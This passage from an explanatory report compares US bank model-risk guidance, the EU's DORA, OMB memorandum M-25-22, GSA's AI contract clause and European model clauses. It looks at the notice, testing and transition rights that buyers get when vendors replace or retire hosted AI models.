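SR 11-7 also suggested quicker checks for models whose code the vendor keeps secret. In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes one input, such as an applicant's income, and checks whether the prediction changes sensibly. In benchmarking, it compares the model's predictions with another model's. A bank can repeat both checks on the day of an update.

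### What US banks have to do in late 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new joint guidance, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance keeps the first three parts of the old approach as sound practice: validating a vendor's model, understanding its design and development data, and continuing to compare its output with real outcomes. Its section on vendors no longer mentions a plan for losing a vendor. However, the agencies' separate 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, which the April letter does not replace, covers contingency plans and the end of a contract.

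A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a purchased credit-scoring model but not a hosted language model that summarises loan applications, although the language model is likely to change more often. For anything the guidance doesn't cover, the bank has to choose suitable controls under its general risk management.

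Even for the models it covers, the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A US bank can use the guidance as a checklist when it negotiates with a vendor, but the guidance does not require the bank to get any particular document.

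The guidance also contains little about updates. It calls for banks to monitor whether a model still works after changes in products, clients, data or markets, but doesn't list changes the vendor makes. It does allow banks to validate a model more often if it changes often.

Rules for generative AI may follow. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would soon request information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. Meanwhile, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on SR 11-7, so many banks will probably keep asking vendors for the documents they requested under it.

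### The EU puts the demands into the contract

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a binding law that has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. It covers the digital services they buy, which would normally include a hosted model, and it makes no exception for generative AI.

Article 30 of DORA lists what the contract must contain. Every contract needs a description of the service, service levels, and termination rights with notice periods. The list is longer if the service supports a critical or important function, such as screening payments for fraud. The contract must then also include:

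- precise performance targets;
- notice of any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to meet the agreed service levels;
- rights for the bank and its supervisor to inspect and audit the supplier;
- a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere.

Article 28 requires an EU bank to have an exit plan for these services in case it loses its vendor.

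Whether a vendor must tell the bank about a new model depends on how the bank writes the service levels. If they cover only uptime and response time, the vendor can replace the model without putting either at risk, and arguably owes no notice. If the contract requires the system to detect at least 95% of known fraud cases in a monthly test, the vendor is much more likely to have to warn the bank about a model change that might lower that figure. The transition period has a similar gap, because the vendor could keep the service running with a different model.

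Under EU rules from 2025 that supplement DORA, a supplier that supports a bank's critical or important functions must also announce material changes to its subcontracting in advance, and the bank can object. A vendor that wanted to move a fraud tool from OpenAI to Anthropic would probably have to give notice. A vendor that moved from one OpenAI model to the next might not, since the subcontractor would stay the same, even if that change affected the results more.

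### What banks get from model providers

The large cloud hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all offer financial customers contract terms written to meet DORA's demands. But the right to audit a host does not stop it from retiring a model. A bank that used GPT-4o through a standard Azure deployment could have had every contract term DORA requires and still faced Microsoft's automatic upgrades in March 2026.

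There is less evidence about what banks learn about the models themselves. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 46% of firms only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all uses. The survey is two years old and did not ask which documents firms had received. Still, financial firms have specialist staff and demanding supervisors, so a manufacturer's accounts department is unlikely to learn more than they do.

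DORA also lets EU authorities directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that buys directly from either of those two therefore has to rely on its contract.

A small EU bank benefits more from DORA than a small US bank does from the April guidance. DORA's contract rules apply to banks of all sizes, with some relief for the smallest firms, so a vendor that refuses them can't properly serve any EU bank's critical functions. The manufacturer is outside DORA, but it could ask whether its vendor already has a contract addendum for banks. Reusing one would be cheaper for the vendor than writing a new one.

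### What M-25-22 tells US agencies to ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-22 in April 2025. The memorandum applies to AI purchases for which agencies sought bids from about October 2025. It tells agencies to write contracts that let them test and monitor an AI system throughout its use and require the vendor to notify them before adding new AI enhancements, features or components.

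The memorandum binds only the agencies, so a vendor has these duties only after an agency has put them into a contract. The contract also has to set the length of notice, because the memorandum does not. It is unclear whether a newer model behind an unchanged product counts as a new component, so an agency that wants notice of such changes should say so explicitly.

### Three versions of one clause

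The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for the whole government, has written a clause that sets deadlines. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cited the OMB memorandum, and GSA has since revised the clause twice.

| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A contractor provides AI or uses it for a GSA contract | A language model processes government data, except in common products such as word processors | The government buys a product with a language model as a material feature, including document tools |
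| Planned model replacement | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | Reasonable efforts to offer both versions for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version |
| Change that makes the system worse | Notice within 7 days of identifying it | The same, with more flexibility in emergencies | Notice within 7 days of identifying it |
| Companies behind the contractor | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four roles | Duties pass mainly to subcontractors that handle government data |

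Three lawyers, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), describe the two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. They report that industry criticised the March draft for its broad scope, its ban on foreign components and the unlimited licence it gave the government. GSA softened or removed all three in June. But the lawyers warned that contractors would still have to get model providers to comply, including providers that might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

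Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious complaints in the second round, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The best-known objections, which included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and a requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles", were not about model changes either. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

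Trade groups objected to the notice rules. BSA, which represents software companies, asked GSA to revise them. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted a risk-based standard to replace the broad term "material change". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft departed from common commercial practice. That is a fair description, since the large model providers' standard terms guarantee no fixed notice, but the lack of a guarantee also explains why a buyer might want the clause. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, asked for a phased introduction and lighter compliance work.

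GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its own purchasing regulation that takes effect without waiting for formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may also add it to existing ones (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA planned to include it from 6 November in its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that agencies can order from. A formal rule, with another round of public comments, will follow.

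The clause therefore binds any vendor whose contract contains it. It overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking. This is a large advantage over the manufacturer's position, because a vendor can't use its online terms to take back what it promised in the clause.

### What happens when the model changes

The final clause seems to have changed 30 days' notice to 30 days' access. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that a contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to give the agency the new model and its documentation while the old one is still available. This is more useful than notice alone because the agency can run the same cases on both versions, but it does not guarantee access.

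The duty is weaker still when another company controls the retirement. The contractor then has to pass on the provider's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. How much time this leaves depends on the provider:

- Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor that used all five days would have told the agency on 7 October, 54 days before the retirement.
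- Google gave 14 days' notice that it would redirect gemini-4-argon on 15 December. The same contractor would tell the agency on 8 December, one week before the switch.

If the provider redirects requests without notice, as Google did on 8 October, the five days may not begin on the day of the change, because the contractor could argue that it had no notice until it read the changelog. An agency that buys directly from the company that runs the model has a stronger claim, since that company chooses the date of the change.

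For changes that make a system worse, GSA's seven-day deadline for notice runs from when the contractor identifies the problem, which can be long after the problem begins. Anthropic told customers about its 2025 routing fault five weeks after the fault began and five days after correcting the routing. If Anthropic identified the cause a day or two before the correction, that notice would have met GSA's deadline. The deadline also gives contractors little reason to look hard for problems.

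The contents of the notice are better than its timing. The contractor must describe the change and its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and any negative effects it found. The last item is close to the "known regressions" line of a regression attestation.

The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, including the vendor's prompt and filters. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. The agency can test every week without waiting for a notice, and it can suspend the model at any time.

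For systems that take several steps by themselves, the agency can get a summary of what the system did, including which model handled a request, as far as the system records this. The summary could show that a safety filter had sent some requests to an older model. The same information would help the manufacturer when its test score falls for no apparent reason.

### Have vendors accepted the clause?

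Vendors have worked under the mandatory clause for less than seven weeks, so their behaviour provides little evidence yet. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that a procurement scholar and a civil liberties group welcomed the changes, while the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw several areas that could keep technology companies out of the public sector. Microsoft declined to comment, and Nvidia and Palantir did not respond.

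On 27 October, eight days after the clause became mandatory, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic. Agencies get 40% off token-based use of Claude models with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). The deal suggests that the clause has not stopped at least one large provider from selling to agencies, but it is not evidence that Anthropic will offer both versions for 30 days whenever it retires a model.

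Small agencies stand to gain the most from the testing clause. An office that spends $20,000 a year on Claude could never have negotiated a testing right with Anthropic, but it gets the same right as a large department if it orders through a GSA contract that contains the clause. It still needs somebody to write and run the tests.

### Model clauses for European public buyers

Public bodies in Europe can use model contract clauses for buying AI. A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated the clauses in March 2025. One version is for systems that are high-risk under the EU AI Act, and a lighter one is for other systems. The high-risk version turns many of the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer. The supplier has to manage risks throughout the contract, keep its documentation up to date and cooperate with audits. The buyer and supplier specify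 details such as the system's purpose and accuracy in annexes.

The European clauses cover more of the system's design than GSA's clause, but they are less specific about replacing a model. They do not set a standard period when both versions are available, so a town buying an invoice tool would have to add one. The town could also write a minimum score into the annex on accuracy, and that minimum would still apply after the model changed.

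These clauses are voluntary. A town can attach them to its tender as an opening position, and a supplier that wants the contract badly enough will accept them. A large provider may decline to bid or insist on its own terms. GSA's clause is harder to refuse because GSA arranges contracts for the whole US government.

### What the manufacturer can copy

Both sets of public clauses are free to use. Zava recommends borrowing the structure of GSA's clause for private contracts, without assuming the buyer has GSA's bargaining power. The manufacturer should ask when the trial period starts and which version of the tool it can call during it. Before signing, it should also try its testing access on the product it will use, not a demonstration.

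The five-day rule is the easiest part to get. If the manufacturer's vendor also sells to US agencies under the clause, it already has to pass on every retirement notice from its model provider. Copying the manufacturer's accounts department on those notices would take almost no extra work.
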